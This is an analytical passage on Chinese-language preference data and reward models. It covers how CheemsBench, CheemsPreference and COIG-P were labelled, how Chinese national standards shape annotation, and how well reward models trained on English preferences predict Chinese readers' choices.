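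One unusual judgement can eliminate all of a prompt's ordered pairs. Suppose the annotators agree that the order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, E, except that the one comparing D, E and A puts E above A. The preferences then form a cycle from A through B, C and D to E and back to A, so all five answers merge and no ordered pairs remain. Reviewers may catch a slip like this, but an annotator's sincere, uncommon preference would have the same effect. The surviving pairs are therefore the less disputed ones, and a reward model's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on pairs that divide readers.

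Wen and colleagues measured contradiction by comparing the original judgements with the final rankings. The conflict rate for human labellers was 20.0% on public prompts and 21.6% on users' prompts. When GPT-4o labelled the same material, the rates were 25.9% and 31.7%.

These rates probably overstate how many individual judgements were wrong. In the greeting example, four of the 15 pairwise judgements (27%) conflict with the final tie (A over B twice, B over D, and D over A), but reversing only D over A would have removed the loop.

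The comparison with GPT-4o is also imperfect. GPT-4o compared two answers at a time, so it could contradict itself within any group of three, which a person who ranks all three at once can't do. On the other hand, the human judgements came from several people, whose different tastes could lead them to disagree, while all of GPT-4o's came from one model. GPT-4o still contradicted itself often enough on users' prompts that a single verdict from it deserves less trust than one from these annotators.

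### Longer answers and later answers

Wen and colleagues also looked for preferences unrelated to quality. GPT-4o tended to choose whichever answer came later, even though it was instructed in bold type to avoid position bias. The human annotators showed no significant preference for either position. For the training set, the researchers therefore shuffled the answers before GPT-4o judged them.

Length affected both. People and GPT-4o tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate, but when it was very large, people tended to prefer the shorter one. The researchers describe these tendencies as not very pronounced. Their own averages suggest that length mattered more for GPT-4o:

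| Collection and labeller | Ordered pairs | Chosen answer (characters) | Rejected answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsBench, public prompts, people | 7,838 | 438 | 454 |
| CheemsBench, users' prompts, people | 9,762 | 437 | 446 |
| CheemsPreference, people | 37,618 | 440 | 433 |
| CheemsPreference, GPT-4o | 332,370 | 458 | 394 |

The answers people chose were within 4% of the length of those they rejected, while the answers GPT-4o chose were 16% longer than those it rejected. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a fuller answer is often better and the prompts differed, but a reward model trained on these labels could easily learn to reward length itself. To counter this, the researchers split the pairs by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter and discarded pairs from the larger group until the two were balanced.

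The table also shows that GPT-4o labelled about 90% of the comparisons in CheemsPreference. The researchers trained a reward model on the human-labelled comparisons and used it to filter GPT-4o's labels. Human preferences therefore influence most of the dataset only through that reward model.

### A reader applying a policy

Annotators scored answers from 0 to 5 using written guidelines on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. An answer that scores 3 basically meets the user's needs but has minor errors, while one that scores 5 meets them and has "brilliant points". Annotators ranked answers with equal scores by overall user preference, "without detailed scoring criteria". They then combined these judgments into a full ranking and checked it against the scores.

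This procedure creates two kinds of label, which look identical in the resulting preference pairs. The label mainly reflects how the guidelines apply if one answer scored 4 and the other 3, but an annotator's sense of what a user would prefer if both scored 4. Annotators also highlighted the faulty passages in answers, which would help explain many of their choices, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the order of the answers.

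When two annotators disagreed, they had to reach a consensus based on the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". If they couldn't, the case went to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team and finally to the algorithm developers, so the people building the system decided some of the hardest questions about what readers value.

Guidelines help 29 people make the same choice on different days, which reduces mislabelling. But they can also remove real differences of opinion before training starts, and no distributional reward model can recover those differences afterwards.

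Under the heading of harmlessness, annotators are told to prefer answers that adhere to "core socialist values", an official Chinese list of twelve values that includes patriotism, justice and friendliness. The heading also covers discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and offensive language. These rules matter when they conflict with what the user asked for. For example, a user might write 我是河南人，帮我写段吐槽老家的脱口秀 ("I'm from Henan; write me a stand-up routine making fun of my home province"). The user would probably enjoy the sharper of two routines. An annotator who applies the rule against biased language might well choose the milder one, because jokes about people from Henan are a familiar form of prejudice. That choice is defensible, but it shows how a trained annotator applied a policy, and the user might have preferred the other routine.

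Labelling under a policy is not unique to China, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers also followed set priorities. The Chinese guidelines are distinctive only in some of their content.

GPT-4o didn't receive the same policy. Its safety criteria mention misleading content, incitement, discrimination, insults and privacy, but not core socialist values. Instead, the researchers told it to judge from a Chinese perspective, without explaining what that meant. The two parts of CheemsPreference therefore follow different instructions, which are what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

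### What the Chinese standards require

In April 2025 Chinese regulators issued two national standards that bear directly on labels. The first is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which mainly concerns services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 security risks. One group of eight carries the title "content that violates core socialist values" and consists of:

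- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- harm to national security, interests or image
- incitement to separatism, or harm to national unity and social stability
- promotion of terrorism or extremism
- promotion of ethnic hatred
- promotion of violence or pornography
- false and harmful information
- other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

In this list, the phrase refers to what an answer must not contain, so an answer to the WeChat prompt can comply without expressing patriotism.

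The same standard requires developers to treat the safety of generated content as one of the main indicators when they evaluate a model's outputs during training. In RLHF, much of that evaluation happens through the reward model's score, so a Chinese developer who follows the standard has reason to build the standard's list of risks into that score or add a separate safety score.

The second standard, GB/T 45674-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking answers to the same prompt according to the annotator's preference, but it limits that preference. Organisers must write separate rules for labels that teach a model to do tasks and labels that teach it to be safe. They must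 train and test annotators on relevant laws, the labelling rules and how to recognise security risks, and only those who pass may work. In a safety pair, the chosen answer must contain none of the listed risks. A reviewer must approve every safety label, and the organiser must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail the check.

Some provisions are only advisory, and the Chinese text marks these with 宜 ("should") instead of 应 ("shall"). Organisers should make at least 3% of their labels safety labels and collect at least 200 for each risk. Safety labels could therefore be a small part of a dataset, and most pairs about dinner invitations or router settings would involve no political rule.

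A less conspicuous provision may affect more labels. Organisers checking task labels must look for answers with a distinctive style or personalised language and count these as defects unless the task specifically requires such writing. The same section calls for diverse data, so the provision may target only verbal tics. Applied strictly, though, it would make the witty comeback to the nosy relative defective just for being witty. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to prefer bland prose even if every annotator liked the livelier answer.

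The standard's sample pairs are very easy to judge. In one, a user who plans to visit Beijing asks for an introduction to the city. The chosen answer describes its history and sights at length, while the rejected one advises going to Nanjing instead. In another, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The chosen answer explains that thermodynamics rules it out, while the rejected one gives design steps and wishes the user success. These examples show annotators what a breach looks like but give little help in choosing between two competent answers that differ in tone.

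### What the standards do not settle

Wen and colleagues published in July 2025, too early for the wording in their guidelines to come from a standard already in force. Their list of protected groups also differs from the standard's. It names sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, which the standard leaves to a general category, while the standard names region, occupation and health. The Interim Measures for generative AI services are a more likely background. Seven government bodies issued them in July 2023, and the first standard lists them in its bibliography. The researchers don't explain why they included the phrase, which might reflect a legal duty, company policy or ordinary caution.

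Outside commentators read the rules more broadly than the wording requires. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, write in the introduction to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, their centre's translation of the draft annotation standard, that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The claim about unflattering portrayals follows fairly directly from the item about harm to the national image. The claim about criticism of Party rule is an inference, since the final list refers to inciting subversion and overthrowing the socialist system but mentions neither the Party nor criticism as such.

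An annotator who has passed an examination on security risks, and whose employer may have to discard the whole batch, has a reason to choose the more cautious answer when the boundary is unclear. It is reasonable to infer that annotators would do so, but the inference rests on their incentives, and evidence for it would have to come from the labels.

Developers can't have their models refuse every sensitive question. The State Administration for Market Regulation's first standard describes a test with at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions drawn from this set. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. A reward model that simply favoured refusals on political topics would help a developer meet the 95% minimum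 but would also push the model over the 5% limit.

It is uncertain how closely developers follow these standards. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. In comments accompanying an English version of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET questions how far officials can enforce its stricter measures when competition in the Chinese AI industry is fierce and releases are rapid. But some of the largest developers have at least agreed on the wording, since Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped to draft both standards and DeepSeek helped to draft the first.

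The annotation standard could also, perhaps unintentionally, help researchers model disagreement and inattention among raters. When annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and must record it. Annotation platforms must log who did what and when. A company that complies therefore has the disagreements, annotator identities and probably decision times that such modelling needs, and could release the data without names.

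### A million pairs labelled by machines

Labelling by hand on this scale takes a lot of work. If 29 annotators each completed 40 three-way comparisons a day, a single round of the five tasks for all 2,492 prompts in CheemsBench would take them about 11 working days, before any second labelling or review. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren et al., 2026) avoids this work by leaving people out of the labelling.

The dataset's Chinese questions came from three mainland websites (Baidu Zhidao, Baidu Tieba and Zhihu), civil service aptitude tests and public datasets, some of them translated from English. Before any answers were compared, the researchers removed near-duplicates, had the language model Qwen2-72B rate the remaining questions, and dropped those that scored below 6 out of 10, which left 92,784 questions.

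Fifteen Chinese and American language models then answered the questions. For each question, the researchers picked one of eight models at random to score the answers, with different instructions for chat, logic, mathematics, fiction, role-play and code. They discarded answers that scored below 5, paired the rest and kept only pairs with a clear gap in score, which left about 1.007 million pairs. The paper's text gives the minimum gap as two points, but its diagram shows that pairs with a gap of exactly two were dropped.

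Using eight scorers keeps any one model's biases from dominating the dataset, as the researchers intended. But only one scorer rates the answers to each question, so the scorers' biases don't cancel out within a pair. Nothing in a pair shows whether GPT-4o or Doubao scored it, so the reward model has to fit a mixture of eight sets of biases with one score. The eight may also share biases that mixing scorers would not remove, such as a preference for headings and bullet points.

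The dataset's size is also somewhat misleading. Chat accounts for 70% of the pairs, and those 702,398 pairs come from 37,323 questions, or about 19 per question. Pairs from the same prompt overlap, as they did in Ouyang and colleagues' data, so a million of them contain much less independent evidence than a million separate choices would.

### Why the human check says little about close calls

To test the labels, Wu and colleagues drew 240 pairs, 40 from each of the six subject areas, and hired postgraduate students who knew language processing. The students judged whether the chosen answer fitted human preferences better than the rejected one and whether it was accurate. The average result was 90.83%, equivalent to 218 of the 240 pairs. Code and chat scored highest, at 95%, and mathematics lowest, at 85%. The published paper mentions three students, but an earlier version, *COIG-P* (2025),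 mentions two, with the same sample size and identical results.

If the sample was random, the true rate across such pairs is probably between about 87% and 94%. In chat, which makes up most of the dataset, 38 of 40 pairs passed, which is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 99%. A mathematics pair can also fail the check because the chosen answer contains an error, even if the rejected one is worse, so the share of pairs the labels order correctly might be higher than the headline figure.

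The result may also be biased in the other direction. The students' question refers to the "chosen" answer. If they could see which answer that was, they were checking an existing label instead of choosing for themselves, and people tend to accept a plausible label. A blind test, in which the students picked the better answer and the researchers then counted how many picks matched the labels, would be more convincing.

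The larger problem is that the students could check only the pairs kept in the dataset, about 11 of the 105 that fifteen answers form for each question. Most of the rest were presumably dropped because the scores were close or an answer fell below the minimum, which would leave the pairs that were easiest for the scorers to separate.

Suppose a scorer's error on each answer follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and there is no other information about the pair. When its scores for two answers differ by two points, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. That falls to 76% at a difference of one point and 64% at half a point. This scorer would pass the students' check despite being unreliable on close pairs. A much more precise scorer would also pass, so the check doesn't distinguish between the two.

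Close pairs are common in practice. When a reward model picks the best of 32 drafts of a WeChat message from the same language model, most of the drafts will be similar in quality, and it has to choose by small differences in tone. COIG-P contains almost no examples of such choices. Wen and colleagues ask annotators to separate answers with equal scores, so their data includes at least some labels for hard decisions.

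The machine labels are cheap, and they probably still teach a reward model to recognise wrong code, arithmetic errors and answers that miss the question. But they are weak evidence of which of two good answers Chinese readers would prefer.

### Translated answers, forum posts and safety pairs

Wu and colleagues list six other public Chinese datasets that predate their own, ranging from about 3,000 to 344,000 pairs. The origins of these datasets affect their labels in different ways.

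The largest of these, HH-RLHF-CN, is a Chinese translation of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same English collection in which Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context. The translation keeps the original labels, which record which answer someone preferred in English, but the reward model is trained on Chinese text that this person never read. This hardly matters for a question about boiling eggs, but a warm English condolence message can become stiff or oddly intimate in Chinese and still be labeled as the better answer.

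The smallest, with about 3,000 pairs, comes from the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Such data has the advantage of being written by Chinese speakers for other Chinese speakers. But where forum votes determine the order, the label also reflects who saw the answer first and how well known its writer was. A reward model receives only the text, so it can't separate these influences from quality. Wu and colleagues point out that drawing on a single site also limits the range of people and subjects.

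CValues, with 145,000 pairs, grew out of a project that measured the safety and responsibility of Chinese language models. Its labels are useful for teaching a model to avoid harmful answers, but not much use for judging whether a wedding toast is funny. A reward model trained only on such pairs would measure how cautious an answer is.

### Whose Chinese

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may not capture all regional variation and that their group of annotators may have biased the preferences. All 29 annotators have bachelor's degrees, unlike most adult speakers of Chinese. Degree holders are probably better at checking facts, but they may also be more comfortable with formal prose than the people who will use the chatbot. If they prefer such prose, the reward model would learn to score it as higher quality.

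Region matters most when the same words mean different things. 土豆 means potato in mainland China but often means peanut in Taiwan. If a user in Taipei asks for a snack made with 土豆 and an answer suggests boiled peanuts, a mainland annotator could reasonably conclude that it ignored the question. Under the guidelines, an answer that completely ignores the instructions scores 0. Converting between simplified and traditional characters would not correct that label.

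The scoring table also gives 0 for an answer in the wrong language, defined as non-Chinese. Written Cantonese is Chinese, but a Mandarin speaker may find a reply such as 唔使客氣 ("you're welcome") awkward or unclear. Someone in Hong Kong who wrote the prompt in Cantonese might find a reply in standard Mandarin just as unnatural. An annotator would need to use both Cantonese and Mandarin to compare such replies fairly.

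COIG-P takes its questions from mainland websites and examinations, along with translations from English, so it contains little about Taiwanese health insurance or renting a flat in Kowloon unless mainland users asked about them. The mainland standards also prohibit content that harms national unity, so on political questions an annotator who follows them may have to reject an answer that many readers in Taiwan would choose.

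Where annotators come from and which variety of Chinese they speak make no difference for many prompts, since a correct proof or a working piece of code is correct in both Taipei and Chengdu. But if the labels don't record these details, a developer can't use them to find out whether a reward model suits readers in Hong Kong.

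## How well reward models predict Chinese readers' choices

The leading reward models of 2024 put the better answer first in about 94% of pairs on a standard English test, but in only about 75% on a test that Chinese annotators labelled from Chinese prompts and answers. Guessing would give 50%. Most models lost much less accuracy when researchers machine-translated the English test. The language accounts for some of the drop on the Chinese test, but that test also had different judges, and its pairs are harder to tell apart.

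The English test is RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs from 23 sources, covering chat, harder chat ("Chat-Hard"), safety and reasoning (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). According to *S2J* (2025), the two responses in a pair differ in subtle but verifiable ways, such as a factual error or a bug in a program.

### Scores on CheemsBench

The native Chinese test is Wen and colleagues' CheemsBench. Its public prompts include university entrance exam questions, mathematics and safety tests, and its other prompts are requests from real users. The researchers average accuracy over task categories, so a small category counts as much as a large one.

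| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | 93.3% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1% | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
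| Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft | 80.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| CheemsRM (Wen and colleagues' own) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

A high English score is a poor guide to the Chinese score. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores almost 13 points higher than RM-Mistral-7B in English, but the two are level in Chinese. Judging by their names, the two small Gemma models both start from Google's Gemma 2B, yet the one that scores 15 points higher in English does no better than guessing in Chinese. If that result is right, the difference must come from the preference training, since the base model is the same. A score so close to 50% could also come from a technical fault in running the model.

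The models predicted choices best on prompts with relatively fixed answers. On the public prompts, they were competent at reasoning but weak in the other categories. On users' prompts, they did well at reasoning and complex instructions, and poorly on tasks that involve understanding. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who reads it, so preferences learned from English speakers should carry over best to prompts with fixed answers.

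Disagreement among the annotators can't easily explain the errors. Wen and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as ties, so the annotators who compared the answers in each remaining pair all ranked them the same way. Only one or two people judged each pair, so another annotator might still have disagreed. Even so, 75% on these pairs is less impressive than the 72% that Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached, because those models had to predict the choices of labellers who often disagreed with one another.

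### Mistakes that fall on the same prompts

A model that makes a few mistakes on every prompt can have the same pairwise accuracy as one that makes many mistakes on some prompts. Wen and colleagues therefore also report exact match, the share of prompts for which the model orders every labelled pair correctly.

The public prompts average 6.84 ordered pairs each. If Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got each pair right 75.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every pair right on about 14% of prompts (0.754^6.84). Its actual exact-match rate is 32.9%. On users' prompts, the same calculation gives 12%, and the actual rate is 31.1%.

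Some of this excess would appear even if every prompt were equally hard. A score places all five answers on one line, so a model that correctly puts A above B and B above C also gets A and C right. Ties contribute too. If one answer beats four tied ones, a model that assigns scores at random will order all four pairs correctly one time in five, because it only needs to score the best answer highest. Four independent guesses would all be right only one time in sixteen. Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft gives an idea of the size of this effect. It is right on only 49.4% of the public pairs, yet its exact match is 10.6%, so a model that has learned nothing useful about these pairs should score about 10% on exact match.

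The rest of the excess probably means that some prompts are much harder for the model than others. On 100 average public prompts, which contain 684 pairs, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B would get about 168 pairs wrong. It orders 33 of the prompts perfectly, so all 168 mistakes fall on the other 67, where its accuracy is only about 63%. The true figure is a little higher if, as seems likely, the perfectly ordered prompts tend to have fewer pairs. CheemsRM orders 50.8% of the public prompts and 43.1% of the users' prompts perfectly. An average of 75% therefore describes a reward model that is reliable on some requests and close to useless on others, and a developer can't tell from the score which requests are which.

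### What changed besides the language

Closer comparisons alone could explain a drop this large. The hypothetical scorer used earlier to examine COIG-P fell from 92% accuracy to 76% when the gap between two answers shrank from two points to one. CheemsBench contains close pairs because it tests every pair in a ranking. When annotators rank five answers without ties, four of the ten pairs are adjacent in the ranking.

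Harder comparisons can lower accuracy substantially even within English. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports RewardBench scores of 98.9% on Chat and 76.5% on Chat-Hard for the reward model InternLM2-20B-Reward, and 96.1% and 76.1% for GPT-4o. But Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B drops only from 95.8% to 91.4%, so difficulty does not explain its fall to 75% on CheemsBench, unless the Chinese pairs are hard in a way that Chat-Hard is not.

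One possible reason a reward model scores poorly on CheemsBench is that it has learned different preferences. The benchmark counts a model's ranking as wrong when it differs from the judgments of 29 annotators who followed a particular set of Chinese guidelines. A model can therefore lose points for ranking two answers as an American labeller would, even if it interprets both correctly.

CheemsRM's results give some support to this explanation. The model predicts 85.7% of the labels on public prompts, so the labels are far from random. Wen and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that scored 73.4% on public prompts and 67.8% on users' prompts when it judged the answers directly. Qwen2.5 handles Chinese well, so most of the 12 to 15 points that CheemsRM gained probably came from learning what these annotators chose, rather than from a better grasp of the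 language.

This also gave CheemsRM an advantage on the Chinese test. Its training labels came partly from the same human annotation procedure as the test labels, and both collections contain real users' requests. Most of the language models that wrote the test answers also wrote training answers, so CheemsRM could have scored higher by recognising which model wrote an answer, a risk that follows from Pukdee and colleagues' formula. Its 91.9% on the English test suggests that it learned more than to recognise the models. Still, 85.7% probably overestimates how often it would agree with Chinese readers recruited by somebody else.

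Translating CheemsBench into English would help separate these explanations. If Skywork's model still scored about 75% on the English version, the main cause would have to be difficulty or a difference in preferences, not the model's Chinese. Having English-speaking annotators label the translated pairs would then help separate those two.

### The English test in translation

Gureja and colleagues took the opposite approach and built M-RewardBench by translating the English RewardBench into other languages with Google Translate. They checked the translations by hand and removed programming tasks that translate badly and prompts that make little sense outside English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This left 2,869 pairs per language. The benchmark covers both simplified and traditional Chinese, but the published results have a single Chinese column.

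| Model | Chinese | Average over all languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (generative) | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o (generative) | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 79.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (generative) | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B (generative) | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B (classifier) | 72.0% | 70.5% |

Each of these models scores close to its average on Chinese, so the language isn't especially hard for them. The average loss relative to English is about 3% for generative models and more than 8% for classifier and implicit models, but losses vary widely. The worst generative model lost 6%, and the worst classifier or implicit model lost more than 13%.

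Scores fell most on ordinary conversation. Among the ten best models, the average loss over all languages was 6.2 points for Chat, 6.0 for Safety, 5.6 for Chat-Hard and 2.3 for Reasoning. (The paper's text gives the Chat-Hard loss as 5.96, which is the Safety figure in its table.) On Chat, URM-Llama-3.1-8B lost 20.8 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

Some of the loss comes from flawed translations. When Gureja and colleagues used NLLB, an open model that translates less well than Google Translate, scores were 1% to 3% lower. GPT-4 Turbo's overall loss is so small that flaws in the translations might explain much of it. The researchers did not test human translations.

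Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the translated pairs and at first agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time. After the researchers filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. But as part of this refinement, the researchers talked to annotators who had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal, then updated their labels to fit what the safety pairs were meant to test. The final figures show that the translations preserve the original labels, but they are weaker evidence that native speakers would have made the same choices unprompted. The researchers didn't report the same check for Chinese.

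### The same models on both kinds of test

A translated test keeps the original prompts, the original answers and the original judges' preferences. If a model scores lower on it than on the English version, the cause must be weaker judgement in the new language or a flaw in the translation. Moving from translated Chinese to native Chinese keeps the language the same, so a further loss has to come from the prompts, the closeness of the answers or the preferences of the judges. Several models have taken all three tests:

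| Model | English | Translated Chinese | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9% | 79.0% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 79.8% | 64.0% or 72.7% | 72.7% or 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.0% | 76.1% | 68.5% | 61.0% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 83.2% | 72.0% | 70.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 58.3% |

GPT-4o has two sets of figures because Wen and colleagues report different ones in their main table (64.0% and 72.7%) and appendix (72.7% and 66.7%). Their overall score matches the main table, but the appendix figures fit the pattern of the other leading models, which all do better on public prompts.

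The models except GPT-4o score 4 to 15 points lower on users' prompts than on the translated test. Llama 3.1 70B loses about 8 points when the English test is translated into Chinese, and another 15 when real Chinese requests and Chinese judges replace the translated test, so language accounts for the smaller part of its drop. Language seems to account for the larger part of the drop for URM-Llama-3.1-8B, which loses 14 points in translation and 9 more on users' prompts.

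These subtractions are rough. The English scores come from Wen and colleagues, and Gureja and colleagues may have obtained lower ones with their own set-up. Gureja and colleagues report losses for URM-Llama-3.1-8B in the four categories that average about 10 points over all languages, whereas using Wen and colleagues' English score gives a loss of nearly 17, so the first step is probably too large for that model. The second step doesn't depend on the English scores, but it compares tests run by two teams with different instructions for the generative models.

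### Verdicts that change with the language

A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts. Suppose it judges the same 100 pairs in English and Chinese and gets 80 right in each language. Its verdicts are identical if it misses the same 20 pairs both times, but they differ on 40 pairs if it misses 20 entirely different ones in Chinese.

Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

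κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With the answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%. The model that changed 40 verdicts gave the same verdict in both languages on 60% of pairs, so its kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. This is low for a model with 80% accuracy in each language.

No model made all the same choices in the other languages as it did in English. The more accurate models weren't always the more consistent ones. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% accuracy and Llama 3 70B averaged 71.8%, but Llama 3 70B's choices changed less. Most of the changes were in chat. Generative models were more consistent on reasoning and safety, where there is more often an answer to check.

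The English and Chinese versions of a pair have the same content, so if a reward model chooses a different response in each, the difference comes from the language or the translation. A developer who has checked a reward model's choices in English therefore can't assume that it will make the same choices in Chinese.

A good reward model should reverse its ranking when the better answer in English becomes the worse one in Chinese, so perfect agreement would not be ideal either. Gureja and colleagues' Indonesian examples include a prompt about making tea from valerian root or kava to ease anxiety. One answer is a refusal and the other explains how to prepare the tea. Readers who grew up with herbal remedies might well find the refusal absurd, but the translated test has only one correct answer for everybody. The researchers acknowledge that M-RewardBench was not designed to test such cultural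 differences.

### Choosing between Chinese translations

One small part of M-RewardBench is based on people's judgements of Chinese text. Gureja and colleagues took it from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators scored five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. Each easy pair contains the best and worst translations of a text, and each hard pair contains two of the other three with similar scores. There are 100 pairs of each kind in each translation direction.

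| Model | English to Chinese, easy | English to Chinese, hard | Chinese to English, easy | Chinese to English, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 80% | 91% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 84% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 85% | 92% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 85% | 84% | 52% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 74% | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | 86% | 75% | 60% | 59% |

With only 100 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the ranking of the top models means little. Taken together, though, the scores show that these models can usually recognise the better of two translations into Chinese, even when human translators scored the two similarly. They are less accurate at choosing between English translations of Chinese texts.

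Qwen1.5 4B Chat picks the better Chinese translation in 75% of hard pairs, but it scores only 54.0% in Chinese on the translated general test, barely above chance. A model can apparently tell good Chinese from bad and still predict poorly which answer a person would want. This fits the evidence from CheemsRM that poor Chinese is not the main obstacle.

### A test made from machine labels

Wu and colleagues' CRBench is also in Chinese, but its labels were originally based on scores from language models. Three postgraduates reviewed pairs drawn at random from COIG-P and kept 1,040 in which the chosen answer was correct and, in their view, fitted human preferences better than the rejected one. They excluded sensitive topics such as sex and politics. Logic, mathematics and code make up 72% of the test, and ordinary chat only 12%.

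| Model | All | Chat | Logic | Maths | Code | Role-play | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 96.1% | 88.3% | 72.6% | 98.0% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 74.1% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 61.7% | 92.1% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| CRM (Wu and colleagues' own) | 69.7% | 79.1% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 92.1% | 43.8% | 63.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 65.9% | 86.8% | 61.3% | 61.7% | 90.1% | 53.8% | 49.4% |
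| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.7% | 62.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 55.6% | 34.1% | 54.9% | 69.0% | 72.3% | 47.5% | 34.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 44.1% | 58.9% | 44.3% | 42.0% | 46.5% | 41.3% | 27.2% |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B led the outside models on CheemsBench but does little better than guessing on CRBench. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B falls from 71.5% on CheemsBench's public prompts to 44.1% on CRBench. On fiction it gets 22 of 81 pairs right, far fewer than random guessing would plausibly produce, which means it consistently gives higher scores to the answers labeled worse in CRBench.

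On CRBench's chat pairs, RM-Mistral-7B gets 86.8% right and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B gets 34.1%, although the two models score similarly on CheemsBench's public prompts (72.1% and 73.4%). The chosen answers in the chat pairs must share some feature that raises one model's scores and lowers the other's. Length is one candidate, because GPT-4o tended to choose longer answers when it labelled data for Wen and colleagues, and OffsetBias's developers trained their model on data meant to remove biases of this kind. Comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers would be an easy check.

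GPT-4o's lead should count for less because it was one of the eight models whose scores produced the labels. Claude was also a scorer, though, and got only 74.1%, so having been one doesn't guarantee a high result. CRM is connected to the labels too, since Wu and colleagues trained it from Llama 3.1 8B on half of COIG-P. It beat every outside classifier model in the test, but got only 35 of 80 role-play pairs right, which is compatible with guessing. Role-play makes up just 2% of COIG-P's pairs, so CRM may not have seen enough of them.

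Results on CRBench also show that reward models are not always best at reasoning. Reasoning was their strong point on CheemsBench, but on CRBench Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores about 54% on logic and mathematics. How the researchers chose the answers evidently affects scores as much as the subject does.

When the two native tests disagree this much, CheemsBench is the better guide to readers' choices because its annotators ranked the answers themselves. CRBench's postgraduates approved or discarded rankings that language models had proposed.

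### Newer models and newer tests

Most of these scores are for models from 2024, and later models do considerably better on the translated test. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report in *CROCO* that the classifier model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 88.2% on M-RewardBench and that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general language model used as a judge, averages 90.8%. The best average in the original study was GPT-4 Turbo's 83.5%.

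The results include separate scores for six European languages but not for Chinese. Skywork's model averages 90.7% on those six. Its average on the other 17 languages, which include Chinese, works out to about 87.3%. For Qwen3.6 the two averages are 91.3% and 90.6%, a gap of only 0.7 percentage points.

Skywork trained this model on preference data entirely in English, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual. It is therefore well suited to a translated test, which only requires it to read the other language and apply English speakers' preferences. A score near 90% shows that changing the language now lowers accuracy less than it used to. These models will probably do better on CheemsBench than those of 2024 did, but the translated scores don't show by how much, because they don't capture where Chinese judges might have different preferences.

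Researchers have moved to harder tests that are not specific to Chinese. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including RewardBench v2, which mostly requires a model to find the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25%. Another of the five, PPE Preference, could still be useful for Chinese. It contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering more than 121 languages, including Chinese, according to *S2J*. Visitors to the site write their own prompts and vote without a company's scoring table. Reporting the Chinese votes separately would give a native test judged by these visitors rather than by trained annotators like Wen and colleagues', and the English votes would provide a comparison collected in the same way.

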